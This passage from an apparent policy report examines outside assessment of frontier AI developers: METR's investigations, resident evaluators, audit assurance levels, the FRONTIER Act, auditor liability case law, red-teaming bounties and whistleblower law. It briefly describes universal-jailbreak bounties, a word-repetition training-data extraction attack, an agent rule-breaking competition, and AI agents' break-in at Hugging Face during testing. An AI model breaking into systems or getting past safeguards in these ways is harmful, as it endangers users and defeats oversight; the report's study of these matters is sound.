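| Who set the questions | Anthropic, with additions by METR | METR | OpenAI set the dates, and METR had seven questions to answer | METR controls its methods and criteria |
| What METR could see | The unredacted report, some internal evidence and answers from staff | Internal models and non-public information | About 1,300 transcripts, but not the main model | Roughly what internal risk assessors see |
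| Who paid | No fee | No fee | No fee, but OpenAI supplied about $400,000 of model use | No fee |
| Who could redact | Anthropic | Each company, for its own information | OpenAI, except for the general scope and terms | Anthropic, within narrow limits |
| Could the developer stop publication? | It reviewed METR's text first | No, but it could withdraw early | It could remove any non-public finding | No |

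### Whether such work is independent

Some critics of the OpenAI investigation objected to calling it independent. OpenAI chose the period, could remove findings, and could decide whether METR would return. It also got good publicity from inviting outsiders. РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки* reports that more than 200 researchers signed an open letter calling for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for assessors against retaliation. It adds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed in September, provides for independent reviews but gives no clear instructions on how to run them.

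METR essentially replies that partial access is better than none. It worried that a harsher report would discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and it admitted that this worry affected some of its editing decisions. Without the investigation, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of what the agents did. METR's terms have also improved, at least at Anthropic. In 2025 Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication, and a year later it gave up any veto over METR's resident team.

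It seems fair to call the investigators' judgement independent, though not their report. The critics are right that METR didn't control what the public could read about OpenAI, but that doesn't show that OpenAI controlled what METR believed. METR stands by its answers to the seven questions, and it published enough about the terms for readers to see how narrow those questions were.

A review based on partial access can still do harm if people mistake it for a general approval of the company. METR's long lists of limitations help careful readers, but a company won't reprint them when it mentions the review in an advertisement. An assessor should therefore insist on the right to correct a developer that exaggerates what the review covered.

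An assessor should also settle in advance what it can do if it discovers a serious danger that the developer wants to keep secret. An assessor with inside access can have much better evidence than a volunteer or a retired expert, so its duty to warn is stronger. If it signs an agreement that forbids any warning, it may later have to choose between breaking the agreement and leaving people in danger. METR's right to dispute redactions publicly partly solves this problem, since METR can at least reveal that something important is missing.

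Developers tend to see outside assessment as adding to their own work rather than replacing it. The Frontier Model Forum points out that developers' own teams know the systems, that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that a lack of common technical standards makes the results hard to compare.

METR's record supports much of this. It couldn't verify some of Anthropic's figures in 2025, and its six days at OpenAI could not replace the company's own investigation. A favourable METR review therefore doesn't fulfil a developer's duty to evaluate, because METR has usually examined only part of what that duty covers.

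The Forum also describes developers as choosing when to bring in outsiders and how deeply to involve them. Internal teams' greater knowledge doesn't by itself justify this arrangement. A developer can reasonably decide when it needs extra virologists to help with a test. But when outsiders are checking the developer's own work, letting the developer choose which work they see makes the check much less useful.

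### Amodei's proposal for resident evaluators

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law with five main elements. One concerns embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would require every frontier company to have them but would exempt smaller companies.

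The idea comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published in September. In the essay, the evaluators' job is to check that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether its models and training processes are sound. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes the claim that evaluators could check a company's conduct "at the level of nuts and bolts".

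A legal requirement for independent assessment would prevent companies from refusing it or quietly withdrawing when it went badly. It would also make assessors less dependent on developers' goodwill. METR has moderated its reports partly because it needs developers to keep inviting it, and it would have less reason to moderate them if developers had to accept an independent assessor.

This second benefit depends on who chooses the evaluators, and at present the developers do. If a law required each company to have evaluators but let the company choose and replace them, an evaluator that wanted to keep the job would still have a reason to be lenient. The comparison with banks is a little misleading here, since bank supervisors work for the government. A public body could choose the evaluators instead, or companies could at least need its approval to dismiss them.

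Continuous access would also solve the problem of a developer limiting an assessment to narrow dates and questions. A resident evaluator at OpenAI who read the security responders' notes on the agents' message board in June might have asked whether anyone had told the leaders responsible for handling incidents. That was before the break-in at Hugging Face, and METR arrived more than two weeks after it. But the evaluator might also have missed the note or misjudged it, as OpenAI's staff did.

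Anthropic's first resident team is small for the task. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of records. Others quoted there were more positive, and John Strand of Black Hills Information Security hoped the practice would become standard. Both can be right, because six people can find serious problems in the places they look, but a lack of findings from them shouldn't reassure anyone about the areas they haven't examined.

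Even if evaluators were required, companies could still object to sharing their secrets. A source told Reuters that to judge a risk, an assessor may need the information a company considers its most valuable property. Companies reasonably fear leaks, because an evaluator might take a secret to a competitor. One measure under discussion would bar people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets, but it would also make it harder for an assessor to compare companies or to warn one about a problem found at another, as Irregular did.

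Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* praises the voluntary commitments of Anthropic and OpenAI but argues that neither company has fully delivered on the promise of employee-like access, because both have intellectual property to hide. A law could define the access more precisely and have a regulator read the unredacted report. The regulator could then judge whether the developer was hiding a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

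Resident evaluators would still not be responsible for the developer's evaluation as a whole. They would sit among its staff, but they would not be members of the company in Collins's sense, because they would not act in its name or commit to following its decisions. They could tell a developer that a test was dangerous, but they could not order the developer to stop it unless the law gave them that power. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) and Diario TI both report that Amodei would give the government the power to block dangerous training and releases. The evaluators' most important duty might therefore be to tell the government promptly when they find something wrong, and the law would have to keep confidentiality agreements from stopping them.

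## Auditors' duties and legal liability

A resident evaluator at an AI company would have no duty to warn the government unless a new law created one. Auditors in other industries already have duties beyond their contracts, because they sign statements for other people to rely on. For example, a bank may lend to a company because an accountant certified the company's books, even though the bank never hired the accountant.

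An auditor who takes on the role must follow the profession's standards. A licensed auditor must also meet the conditions of the licence, and the licensing body can revoke it. Legislators and courts can also make auditors liable to people who didn't hire them. The company is still responsible for keeping honest books, while the auditor is responsible for checking them carefully.

### What an auditor can conclude

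Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI audits that would check a developer's safety claims and its compliance with standards, using deep, secure access to non-public information. The audits should cover the whole company, because a model can do harm inside the company even if it is never released.

How much an audit proves depends on how hard the auditor looked, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

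| Level | Typical length | Access | What the auditor might conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model through an external interface, and some internal information | There are no glaring problems with this system | Differences between the company's documents and what its staff do |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of test logs, records of decisions, past incidents, interviews across departments | The company ran the tests it described and followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
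| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, and authority to examine any system or decision | The company has no large training runs that it hasn't disclosed | Deception that corrupts the auditor's own monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several independent teams | The company complies, even if it has tried to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating |

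At the hypothetical developer, three people warned the evaluation lead that the biology test left out photographs. An AAL-1 auditor would probably never learn of the warnings, because auditors at that level accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. An AAL-2 auditor would rerun some of the tests, read the records of the release decision and interview staff, so they would have a fair chance of finding the warnings.

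Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-year and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 would be feasible in 2027 at the earliest, with heavy investment. They roughly estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 several million dollars a year.

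Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. An audit of the model that the hypothetical developer tested in March would have lapsed in April, when engineers retrained the model.

METR takes no fee for its voluntary assessments, but commercial auditors usually charge the company they are checking. To limit the pressure this creates, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and work on standard terms, so that developers can't shop around for a lenient firm. People moving between developers and audit firms would have to wait for a period before starting the new job. Brundage and colleagues also want a body to inspect audit firms, as one already does for American accounting firms, and to have the power to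 withdraw their accreditation.

These safeguards get stricter at higher levels. AAL-1 requires only standard conflict-of-interest disclosures, while AAL-2 adds the waiting periods and requires auditors to have income from several sources. Auditors must be paid by someone other than the audited company only at AAL-3 and above. The strongest protection therefore applies only at levels that nobody can reach yet, even though an auditor's incentive to please a paying client is the same whether the audit lasts three weeks or three years.

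### Two kinds of auditor in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July, would write some of these ideas into American law. It has separate rules for "large" and "very large" developers.

A large developer is one that, over the previous three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Every year it would have to hire an outside auditor to check whether it had complied with its own published safety framework. It could not hire an auditor if either had a financial interest in the other. It could pay the auditor, but the payment could not depend on the result.

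The auditor would have to describe any serious departures from the framework and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of the framework have enough authority to carry it out. The lead auditor would sign the report, and the developer would then have 30 days to publish a redacted copy.

The ban on financial interests would stop a developer from owning part of its auditor, but it doesn't obviously stop an auditor from depending on one developer for most of its income and worrying that the developer will hire a different firm next year.

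Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers are those that took in more than $5 billion over three years and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. There are roughly five, according to *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*. They would need both the annual audit and an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough, not only whether the company follows its own rules. A developer could therefore pass the audit by following a weak framework and still fail verification. Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so the verifier would have to estimate both.

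A verifier would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften a finding before officials read it. The developer could redact the public version. A senior person at the verifier would sign a certification that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, that the verifier was qualified and had no conflicts of interest, and that the assessment followed the rules.

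Verifiers would also have a legal duty to warn. A verifier that concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. If new information undermined an earlier finding, the verifier would have seven days to report that. Developers could impose only narrow confidentiality requirements to protect their secrets, and these wouldn't excuse a verifier from reporting.

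The Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier had misled the department about its methods, seriously departed from them, lost its independence from the AI industry or failed in its other duties, or if its methods became obsolete. It would also have to revoke the licence if a model the verifier assessed turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. This last ground is the harshest, with no exception for a verifier that did careful work and missed a danger nobody could have foreseen.

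### When a verifier hires a specialist

A verifier may subcontract part of an assessment, for example by hiring a virology laboratory to examine the biology tests, but it remains fully responsible for the assessment and the report. The subcontractor must also meet every obligation that would apply to the verifier for that part of the work, including the rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality.

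If the laboratory's director secretly has a conflict of interest that the rules prohibit, the laboratory has broken the rules. The verifier must still answer for the report that depends on the laboratory's virology, even though it didn't do that work itself.

Under the bill, a verifier that hires a specialist keeps its own duty, and the specialist takes on the same obligations. Europe's code of practice, by contrast, leaves external evaluators' duties mostly to their contracts.

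### Immunity, whistleblowers and the bill's prospects

Under the bill, developers that broke the rules on audits or verification would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill also prohibits verifiers from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but sets no fine for it. A dishonest verifier could lose its licence, and existing law makes it a crime to lie to a federal agency about something material.

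Under the bill, if a catastrophic risk from a model becomes real, the licensed verifier that assessed the model would be immune from all claims for the resulting losses, with one exception. If the verifier's wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury, the injured people, or representatives of those injured or killed, could sue. They would have to prove their case by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects vaccine makers, among others, during health emergencies. Under that definition, the verifier must have acted intentionally for a wrongful purpose, known that it had no justification, and disregarded an obvious and very serious risk, so even extreme carelessness would not be enough.

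The exception to immunity doesn't cover property damage. If a cyberattack destroyed $2 billion of property but injured nobody, the owners couldn't recover anything from a verifier that had deliberately lied about the model. Annual compliance auditors need no licence under the bill, so they would get no immunity. It is unclear whether subcontractors would be immune, because the bill puts them "in the place of" the verifier but grants immunity only to licensed organisations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office mentions the ban on misrepresentation but not the immunity.

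The bill doesn't protect whistleblowers either. An earlier draft, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would have prohibited developers from retaliating against whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The advocacy group ARI complains in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers have no way to report violations. The bill does let any member of the public confidentially report a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control over a model. But skipping a promised test isn't such an incident, and an employee who reported an incident would have no new protection against dismissal. These gaps also weaken the audits, because auditors often need employees to tell them what the company's documents leave out.

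In early December 2026, the FRONTIER Act was still a bill. The House had referred it to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). According to Saxena (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026), Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a full House vote might be possible in December.

On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revised version of the bill. The original would stop states from imposing new audit requirements on developers, but the revision would leave stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revision would also expand independent verification and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports. Trahan had not released the full text by the end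 of November, so the immunity clause may change. If the bill hasn't passed when a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### What auditors owe to strangers

Without a special law, a third party who loses money because of a bad audit usually has a weak claim. In the classic American case, auditors certified a balance sheet showing that Fred Stern & Company, a New York rubber importer, was worth more than $1 million when it was insolvent. They supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders and others. One lender, Ultramares, lost money when Stern collapsed.

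In *Ultramares v Touche* (1931), New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that a careless slip could expose auditors to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But the court let the lender sue for fraud, because a jury might conclude from such a poor audit that the auditors didn't genuinely believe what they had certified.

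Britain's House of Lords took a similar view of negligence in *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought shares in Fidelity, an electrical company, and then taken it over. It claimed to have relied on accounts that wrongly showed a profit. The Lords held that Fidelity's auditors owed Caparo no duty of care as an investor. The law required the audit to help shareholders collectively supervise the directors, not to help people decide which shares to buy.

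Many American states are a little more generous to plaintiffs than *Ultramares*. They follow section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, under which a careless auditor can be liable to a limited group of people if it knew that its client would pass them the report and they lost money by relying on it in the kind of transaction the auditor had in mind. Under a wider rule in the same section, someone with a public duty to provide information can be liable to everyone the duty is meant to protect. This rule might apply to an AI auditor whose report the law requires, but it would cover only financial losses.

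Courts are more willing to protect people from physical harm. Under section 324A of the *Restatement*, someone who undertakes a service for a client, and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect third parties, can be liable for physical harm caused by their carelessness. They can be liable if their carelessness increased the risk, if they had undertaken to perform a duty that the client owed the injured person, or if the harm occurred because the client or the injured person relied on them.

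Suppose the builder asks an inspector to check the wiring in the extension, and the inspector misses a bad joint that later starts a fire. The inspector could be liable if the builder had cancelled another check because the inspector was coming, or if the inspector had agreed to carry out the safety check that the builder owed the people living there. If neither is true, the inspection left the house no more dangerous than before, and the inspector may not be liable. Section 324A can apply to unpaid inspectors too, so it could in principle cover the volunteer who offered to check a model's answers about toxins.

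English courts have drawn a similar line between injuries and other losses. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a home-built plane as fit to fly owed a duty of care to a passenger hurt when it crashed. But in *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), a surveyor let a cracked ship sail after temporary repairs, and it sank. The House of Lords held that the surveyor's organisation owed no duty of care to the owners of the lost cargo, partly because shipping law already divided such losses between cargo owners and shipowners.

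### The breast-implant certifier

The closest parallel to an AI audit may be TÜV Rheinland's review of PIP, a French manufacturer of breast implants. European law required PIP to have an outside body approve its quality system, and PIP hired TÜV, a German certification company. PIP secretly filled many of its implants with industrial silicone. TÜV made repeated visits over more than a decade, all announced in advance, and did not discover the fraud. French regulators exposed it in 2010.

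Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV, arguing that it could have uncovered the fraud by looking at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the products or examine business records. But if a certifier had evidence that a product might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps needed to do its job. The court left it to national law whether patients could claim compensation.

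Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim later that year, but in another case in 2020 it accepted that certifiers can in principle be liable to patients. French courts disagreed with one another for years, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV had been negligent. TÜV maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

Much of the dispute was about how suspicious a certifier should be. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, an AI auditor also assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it. Under the European court's approach, an auditor at those levels could probably defend itself if a developer had hidden an entire training run. Its defence would be much weaker if an employee had mentioned the hidden run in an interview and the auditor had not followed up.

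### A certified framework and an injured teacher

Suppose the hypothetical developer's framework requires biology tests for every kind of input its models accept. An auditor working at AAL-2 certifies that the developer has followed the framework. The auditor's team has read the biology test, which contains only written questions, and knows that the model accepts photographs, but nobody notices that the test doesn't meet the framework's requirement. The developer has scheduled a test with photographs but cancels it when the certificate arrives. Months later, a criminal grows a virus by showing the model photographs of failed experiments and using its help. Three people fall seriously ill, and one of them, a teacher, sues the auditor in an American court.

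The teacher's injury is physical, so *Ultramares* doesn't block the claim, and an audit of catastrophic risks is clearly meant to protect people outside the company. The teacher had never heard of the auditor and can't have relied on it, but under section 324A it can be enough that the developer relied on the auditor when it cancelled its test. The claim would be much weaker if the developer had never planned a test. The teacher could still argue that the auditor had taken over the developer's duty to test, but the auditor had agreed only to check compliance.

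The teacher must then show that the auditor was careless. This should be fairly easy, because an AAL-2 audit is supposed to find differences between what a company promises and what it does. It would be harder if the auditor had worked at AAL-1 and had said clearly in its report that it relied on the developer's own account of its tests.

Causation may be the hardest part to prove, because the teacher has to show that the harm would probably not have happened if the auditor had done its job. Suppose experts think the photograph test had an 80 per cent chance of revealing the danger. The developer had already ignored three warnings, so the jury puts the chance that it would have acted on the result at only 50 per cent. The chance that a good audit would have prevented the illness is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, so the teacher loses. If the jury puts the second figure at 80 per cent, the chance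 rises to 64 per cent and the teacher wins. A client's record of ignoring warnings can therefore help the auditor's defence. The criminal's part in the harm probably wouldn't relieve the auditor of liability, because misuse by criminals is one of the dangers the audit was meant to guard against.

If the teacher wins $4 million and the jury assigns a quarter of the fault to the auditor and the rest to the developer, some states would let the teacher collect the whole sum from either company. In others, the auditor would owe only $1 million. A bank that lent the developer money after seeing the certificate on the developer's website would probably recover nothing from the auditor, unless the auditor knew the developer wanted the certificate to get such a loan.

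Suppose the FRONTIER Act had been in force and a licensed verifier had made the same mistake. The bill's immunity covers only catastrophic risks, and the bill, like California's SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. If three people fell ill, the teacher could probably still sue, although the verifier would argue that the immunity also covers a smaller outbreak from the same danger. If 60 people fell seriously ill, none of them could sue without proof of wilful misconduct, so the verifier would have more protection from lawsuits if its mistake hurt more people.

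### Whether auditors should be liable

The best reason to make auditors liable is that their clients usually choose and pay them, while the people in danger have no say. The risk of a lawsuit gives auditors a reason to consider those people. Liability also gives victims someone else to sue if the developer goes bankrupt. Few people would object to liability for dishonesty, and even Cardozo, who worried about ruining auditors, let a fraud claim against them continue.

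Liability for honest mistakes is harder to defend, because the damages could far exceed what an auditor earns. An AAL-2 audit might bring in $1 million. If it carries a one in 1,000 chance of a $1 billion judgment, the expected cost of being sued equals the entire fee. Competent firms with money and reputations to lose would be the first to leave the market. Those that stayed might be firms with few assets, which have less to fear from a judgment they could never pay. Auditors might also write reports too cautious to be informative.

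Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, prefers to rely on licences. It praises the FRONTIER Act for letting the government revoke a verifier's licence when its work fails in practice. Revocation is a serious threat to a verifier's business and doesn't require a victim to spend years in court, but it doesn't compensate anyone who was harmed. The government might also hesitate to revoke a licence if there were only two or three verifiers, since closing one could leave some developers without a verifier.

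Liability could also let developers shift blame to auditors. Brundage and colleagues see an advantage in audits helping companies show in court that they took reasonable care. That seems fair for a hospital that buys an AI system and can't examine it in detail, but much less fair for the developer, which knows more about its model than the auditor does. The hypothetical developer had received three warnings about photographs, and no certificate could make it reasonable to ignore them. In a state where each company pays only its own share of the damages, the developer might even benefit from hiring a careless auditor with no money, because the victim would never receive the auditor's share.

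A sensible law would therefore make the developer liable to victims in full, whatever the auditor did. It could then limit the auditor's liability without leaving victims unpaid, at least while the developer is solvent. One merit of the FRONTIER Act's immunity is that it appears to cover claims by developers as well as by victims, so a developer couldn't pass the cost of a catastrophe on to its verifier.

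In other respects the immunity goes too far, because it protects auditors who are grossly careless and, where only property is lost, those who lie. Brundage and colleagues suggest a narrower legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice, designed carefully to avoid a gap in liability. Legislators could also cap liability for ordinary negligence, require auditors to insure up to the cap, and leave liability for dishonesty uncapped. With a cap of $20 million, the same one in 1,000 risk would cost the auditor an expected $20,000, or 2 per cent of the fee. A competent firm could afford that, and its insurer would want to know how carefully it works.

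## Volunteers, freelance red-teamers and former employees

An auditor can negotiate terms with a developer and insure itself against mistakes. A biologist who spends a weekend attacking a model for a prize has to accept the developer's terms, and someone who tests a released model uninvited may be breaking them. Former employees may have signed agreements that restrict what they can say for years after they leave. Any of these people can have a duty to warn, since being able to help may be enough to create one. The consequences they face for warning depend mostly on their contracts and on employment law.

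### Networks, prizes and public events

OpenAI opened its Red Teaming Network in 2023 to experts in many fields, including chemistry and law. It chose members from the applicants and called on them when a project needed their knowledge, sometimes for only five to ten hours a year.

In 2025 OpenAI also offered prizes for getting past GPT-5's biology safeguards. Contestants had to find a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that defeats the safeguards for any dangerous question. The prompt had to get GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry from a fresh chat without setting off the moderation system.

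| | Red Teaming Network, at its launch | GPT-5 biology bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | For work on projects | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, less for partial success |
| Access | By application, then invitation to particular projects | By application or invitation |
| Confidentiality | Often a nondisclosure agreement with no fixed end | A nondisclosure agreement covering prompts, answers, findings and communications |
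| What to report | Whatever the project calls for | A prompt that works on all ten questions |
| What members may publish | Their own research, but often not their findings from projects | Nothing the agreement covers, unless OpenAI allows it |

The bounty's agreement covered communications with OpenAI as well as the jailbreaks, so a contestant couldn't tell the public if the company had known about a serious flaw for six months and not fixed it. A working jailbreak should be kept secret because anyone who reads it can use it, but a narrower agreement could protect the prompt and still let the contestant publish when they reported the flaw, how serious it was and whether the company had fixed it.

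Anthropic ran a more open test in February 2025, when it invited the public to attack a new set of safeguards for a week. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight levels, and one found a universal jailbreak. In an earlier bounty for invited testers, nobody had found one in about 3,000 hours, though that version of the safeguards also refused many more harmless questions. Anthropic paid out $55,000, or about $15 per hour of work, but nearly all the participants got nothing.

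Some events are much larger, with more different attacks than any developer could pay its own staff to try. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, more than 2,200 people took turns attacking models from eight companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al.) describes a 2025 competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to trick 22 AI agents into breaking their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

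Contestants look for whatever wins the prize. People competing to get answers to ten set questions have little reason to consider whether those are the right questions. A developer can learn from a contest how well its safeguards resist certain attacks, but it still has to work out for itself which dangers to test for.

### Testing without an invitation

Most developers forbid users to get around a model's safeguards, which is what a red-teamer tries to do. A researcher who tests a public model without permission may lose their account and could in theory face a lawsuit. When the artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney would reproduce scenes from films, the company suspended Southen's account.

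Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that fear of such reactions discourages useful research. They don't think developers' own access programmes are a good substitute, because a company can leave out the critics it likes least. They ask developers to promise two protections to people who research safety in good faith and follow sensible rules for disclosing what they find: a legal safe harbour, under which the developer would not sue them, and a technical safe harbour, under which it would not close their accounts.

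The second promise is harder to keep, because a researcher's request for a nerve-agent recipe looks just like a criminal's. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance, or that developers could give suspended users a reason and a proper appeal. The legal promise gives little help to criminals who call their attacks research, since it protects only people who meet its conditions, and a developer could still argue in court that someone had not met them.

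More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal. OpenAI had already promised not to pursue people who looked for ordinary security flaws, and after seeing an early draft it extended the promise to some research on model behaviour. In January 2026, the bug bounty company HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its clients can adopt. Europe's code of practice goes further by protecting some independent evaluators from retaliation, but it probably doesn't protect a hobbyist whom none of the code's signatories has accepted as an evaluator.

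American law has changed less. In 2024 the Library of Congress refused to exempt research on AI's trustworthiness from the copyright rule against breaking digital locks. Its Copyright Office thought the researchers' main problem was companies' terms of service and account bans, which an exemption wouldn't remove. That is a good reason to ask the companies to change those policies.

Researchers who are free to test a model may still have nowhere to send their results. In late 2023, researchers published a way to make GPT-3.5 reveal pieces of its training data by asking it to repeat one word forever, about three months after they had told OpenAI. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that a flaw in one model often exists in others, so a report to one company may leave the rest exposed. The paper proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, broader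 disclosure programmes at each developer, and a shared centre that would pass each report to every company it might affect.

The break-ins during Irregular's tests show why such a centre would help. Irregular could warn the other developers only because they happened to be its customers. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats with one another, which covers part of what the centre would do. But a volunteer who finds a flaw in four companies' models still has to contact all four, and may get four different answers about what is safe to publish.

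### What former employees have signed

People who leave a developer usually remain bound by a confidentiality agreement. This is reasonable, since many of them know secrets that a competitor would pay for. Some have also signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. This can cover opinions and facts that are already public, so it is much harder to justify as a way of protecting secrets.

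Equity can make either kind of agreement very expensive to refuse. Employees at AI companies often receive much of their pay as a stake in the company that vests, or becomes theirs to keep, over several years. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or lose equity that had already vested. According to the San Francisco Public Press, former OpenAI researcher William Saunders told a Senate committee that the agreement also forbade people to mention that they had signed it.

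Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). After press reports on the agreements, OpenAI told most former employees that it would not hold them to their promise of silence. In June 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing promises of silence about risks, set up anonymous reporting channels, and tolerate public warnings when other channels had failed.

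Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July 2024 that the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. These were improvements, but companies promised them under public pressure. A company can also pressure former staff without a non-disparagement agreement. Shares in a private company are hard to sell unless the company arranges a sale, so a former employee may worry about being left out of the next one.

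The law has changed a little since then. SB 53 prohibits developers from using contracts or policies to stop certain employees from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities. According to the Public Press, it protects salary and benefits but doesn't mention equity. Senator Chuck Grassley still thought severance and nondisclosure agreements deterred whistleblowers enough to require a federal law. By the time his office published *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups had written in support of his bill.

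Current employees also have reason to be careful. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues don't claim to know who is right, but they argue that the difficulty of proving retaliation is itself a warning to other employees who are thinking of speaking up.

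### Who can report a danger in California

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to a manager, the Attorney General or a federal authority that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. The developer may not punish them if they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported.

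It isn't clear exactly who counts as a covered employee. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that, read broadly, the term could include everyone who works on information security, because the theft of a model can be a critical safety incident. Read narrowly, it might include only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide, and an employee who wrongly assumes they are covered could lose their job before it does.

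Other employees can still report violations of the law, including SB 53. If the hypothetical developer's published framework promised biology tests for every kind of input, a salesperson who learned that nobody had tested photographs could report the broken promise as a violation. Without such a specific promise, the salesperson would have no clear protection under SB 53 for reporting the same danger.

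The protection for reporting dangers also has a high threshold, since it covers only what SB 53 counts as a catastrophic risk. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and a model that threatened hundreds of people separately over several months might not either. An employee who saw a person use a model to plan a huge cyberattack might also not be covered, because the rule on cyberattacks concerns models that act without meaningful human oversight. The fired OpenAI executive's concerns about children would probably not have qualified unless OpenAI had also broken a law.

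Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally, send them monthly updates on the investigation and inform the company's directors every quarter. LawAI notes that employees can use this channel if they believe their report in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. An honest employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim if the company identified and punished them.

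If a company retaliates, the law shifts much of the burden of proof to it, and a court can order it to stop. Lawyers disagree about how much money an employee could recover. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes SB 53 for not specifying back pay or compensatory damages. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* assumes that employees can sue for any harm they suffer, and LawAI agrees. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is too little to matter to a large developer.

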